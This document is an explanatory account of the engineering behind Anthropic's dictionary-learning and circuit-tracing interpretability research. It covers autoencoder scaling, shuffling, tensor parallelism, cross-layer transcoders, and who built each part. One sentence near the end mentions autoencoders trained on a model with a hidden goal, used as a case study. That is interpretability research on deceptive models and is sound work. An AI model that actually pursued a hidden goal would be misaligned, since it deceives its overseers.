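Bricken and colleagues expected engineering to matter even more in larger models. They estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters, and said it might cost more to train than the original model. They wrote that much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem".

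### Training autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

The team trained three autoencoders for the 2024 paper. The largest had 256 times as many features as the largest one from 2023.

| Autoencoder | Features | Dead at the end of training | Features still in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

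Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest autoencoder was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

All three autoencoders were trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training on it takes less compute. Hoagy Cunningham, with help from Templeton, first checked that dictionary learning would work there.

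Training at this scale involves many computing jobs, and some can't start until others have finished. The team built a framework to manage them automatically. Conerly, Templeton and Henighan produced the initial design, Henighan made a prototype, and Marcus built the core orchestrator that the team used for the paper. Templeton made it possible to run some of the jobs without repeating the rest. Marcus and Brian Chen built a web page for tracking the jobs' progress.

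The next step was to run Sonnet on a large amount of text and save its activations for training the autoencoders. Templeton and Conerly expanded the system for collecting activations to handle much larger datasets.

The activations then had to be shuffled, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and have related activations. Without shuffling, a training batch could contain a lot of one subject and nothing of most others. Shuffling is much harder when the dataset is too big for a single machine's memory. Marcus, with Conerly's help, wrote a version that worked at this scale. It was probably an important part of the system, since Ameisen and colleagues found a year later that leaving out the shuffle made their own training significantly worse.

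Templeton wrote the code that split an autoencoder across several chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. Each chip holds part of the autoencoder and does part of every calculation, so the autoencoder can be larger than one chip's memory. Templeton and Conerly also sped up data loading so that chips would spend less time waiting for data.

The team also had to decide how to divide its computing budget between features and training steps. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of steps, so a larger autoencoder gets fewer steps on the same budget. Jack Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan ran experiments on this trade-off and found that as the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used this analysis to choose the length of the 34-million-feature run.

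Conerly argued for regularly training a standard set of autoencoders as baselines, and built and ran the system for this with Marcus. Researchers could compare new ideas with the baselines and also see when a code change had accidentally made training worse. Such checks are especially useful in dictionary learning because a worse autoencoder still produces features, some of which will look convincing.

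Conerly, Templeton, Bricken and Marcus carried out most of the experiments that improved the training algorithm. One of the larger improvements was the change to the sparsity penalty that Bricken had proposed. For a set of activations x, the new version of the autoencoder minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖Wᵢ‖

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, Wᵢ is the vector that gives its direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. If the penalty counted only fᵢ(x), the autoencoder could cheat by making every feature weaker and every vector longer, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The 2023 version prevented this by fixing the length of each vector at one. Multiplying by the length removes the advantage of cheating and lets the lengths vary.

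Much of the remaining work was maintenance. Templeton and Conerly were mainly responsible for dealing with failed software tests, and both fixed bugs in the machine learning code. Templeton also organized a code clean-up with nine other people, including researchers such as Lindsey and Nick Turner. Bricken added support for images with help from Edward Rees.

Even with this engineering, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all with their current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

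### What did Conerly, Jones and Citro build?

Conerly, Andy Jones and Craig Citro are often named together for infrastructure, but their credits differ a lot.

Jones extended the system in 2024 so that researchers could record a model's activations and inject altered ones, which lets them test whether a change inside the model causes a change in its output. Chen and Emmanuel Ameisen built on Jones's work with tools for removing features (ablation) and calculating attributions. Attributions come from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model. Ameisen added the code that turns these gradients into a score for each feature.

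Citro and Ameisen then expanded the tools to handle millions of features. Attribution is especially useful at that scale because it takes much less compute than removing features one at a time. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between a feature's attribution and the effect of removing it. The correlation between a feature's activity and that effect was only 0.12, so looking for the most active features would have been a poor way to find the influential ones.

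Jones has only one direct credit in the 2024 statement, though the work of Chen and Ameisen shows that the contribution was significant. Citro has more credits, but several are for research or for producing the paper. For example, Citro identified the feature for errors in code, led the work on it, and helped build the system that rendered the paper.

Conerly's credits are by far the broadest of the three, covering nearly every stage of the 2024 training system as well as speeding up the steering interface and the tool for finding images. In 2021, Conerly's only individual credit was for giving feedback on ways of explaining the paper's ideas.

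Templeton and Marcus have a stronger claim than Jones or Citro to be named for the 2024 infrastructure. Besides working on the orchestrator, the shuffle and the baselines, Marcus worked with Henighan on a server that ran the autoencoders on request, which several of the team's interactive tools used. Templeton worked on almost as many parts of the training system as Conerly, and alone wrote the code for splitting autoencoders across chips.

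### The heavier load in 2025

For the 2025 papers, the team replaced the sparse autoencoder, which works at a single point in a model, with a cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the calculations of the neurons in every layer, and each of its features can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. This makes attribution graphs simpler but training harder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens.

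Ameisen and colleagues explain the difficulty in an appendix. Each chip stores some of the features. For every batch, it receives activations and computes a partial prediction from its own features. The chips then exchange and add up these partial predictions, and each chip uses the total to adjust its features.

An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder predicts the output of all of them. Each chip does the same amount of computation, but the traffic between chips grows in proportion to the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise anyone building such a system to spend more time optimizing network communication.

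Collecting the data raised a similar problem. In 2024 the team needed activations from only the middle of the model, but now it needed them from every layer. The model runs through all its layers anyway, so this took no extra calculation, but the team had to move many times more data to storage. It rewrote parts of its collection code to handle the increase.

To help other researchers plan, the appendix estimates the computing time needed for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. A cross-layer transcoder takes more computation per feature than separate transcoders for each layer, but it needs fewer features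 to perform as well. With the same amount of computation, Ameisen and colleagues found it better on some measures and about as good on others.

The team put off making the software skip inactive features. Usually at most a few hundred features are active on a token, so skipping the rest could avoid most of the arithmetic. The network would then be even more likely to be the bottleneck.

Making the graphs takes further computation. The software works backwards from each feature or output in the graph to find what influenced it, so the amount of computation rises with the number of active features. To save time, it can start from the output and trace the most influential features first.

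The author marks on *Circuit Tracing* do not separate engineering from research, so they only roughly indicate who did the engineering. Ameisen and Citro, who had expanded the attribution tools in 2024, are core contributors, while Marcus and Jones are not.

The acknowledgments credit two non-authors with more specific contributions. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma trained sparse autoencoders on a model with a hidden goal, which the team used in one of its case studies. Senthooran Rajamanoharan discussed with the authors how to implement JumpReLU, a rule that keeps a feature off until its input passes a threshold.

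### The open-source library

*Circuit Tracing* includes advice on training transcoders and an outline of the code for simplifying graphs, but other researchers still had a lot to build themselves. In May 2025, two months after the paper, Anthropic released an open-source library for making attribution graphs of openly available models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it as members of the company's Anthropic Fellows research programme. Neither is an author of *Circuit Tracing*. Decode Research, a separate organisation, connected the library to Neuronpedia, its website for exploring the features of language models, so that people could make and view graphs in a browser.
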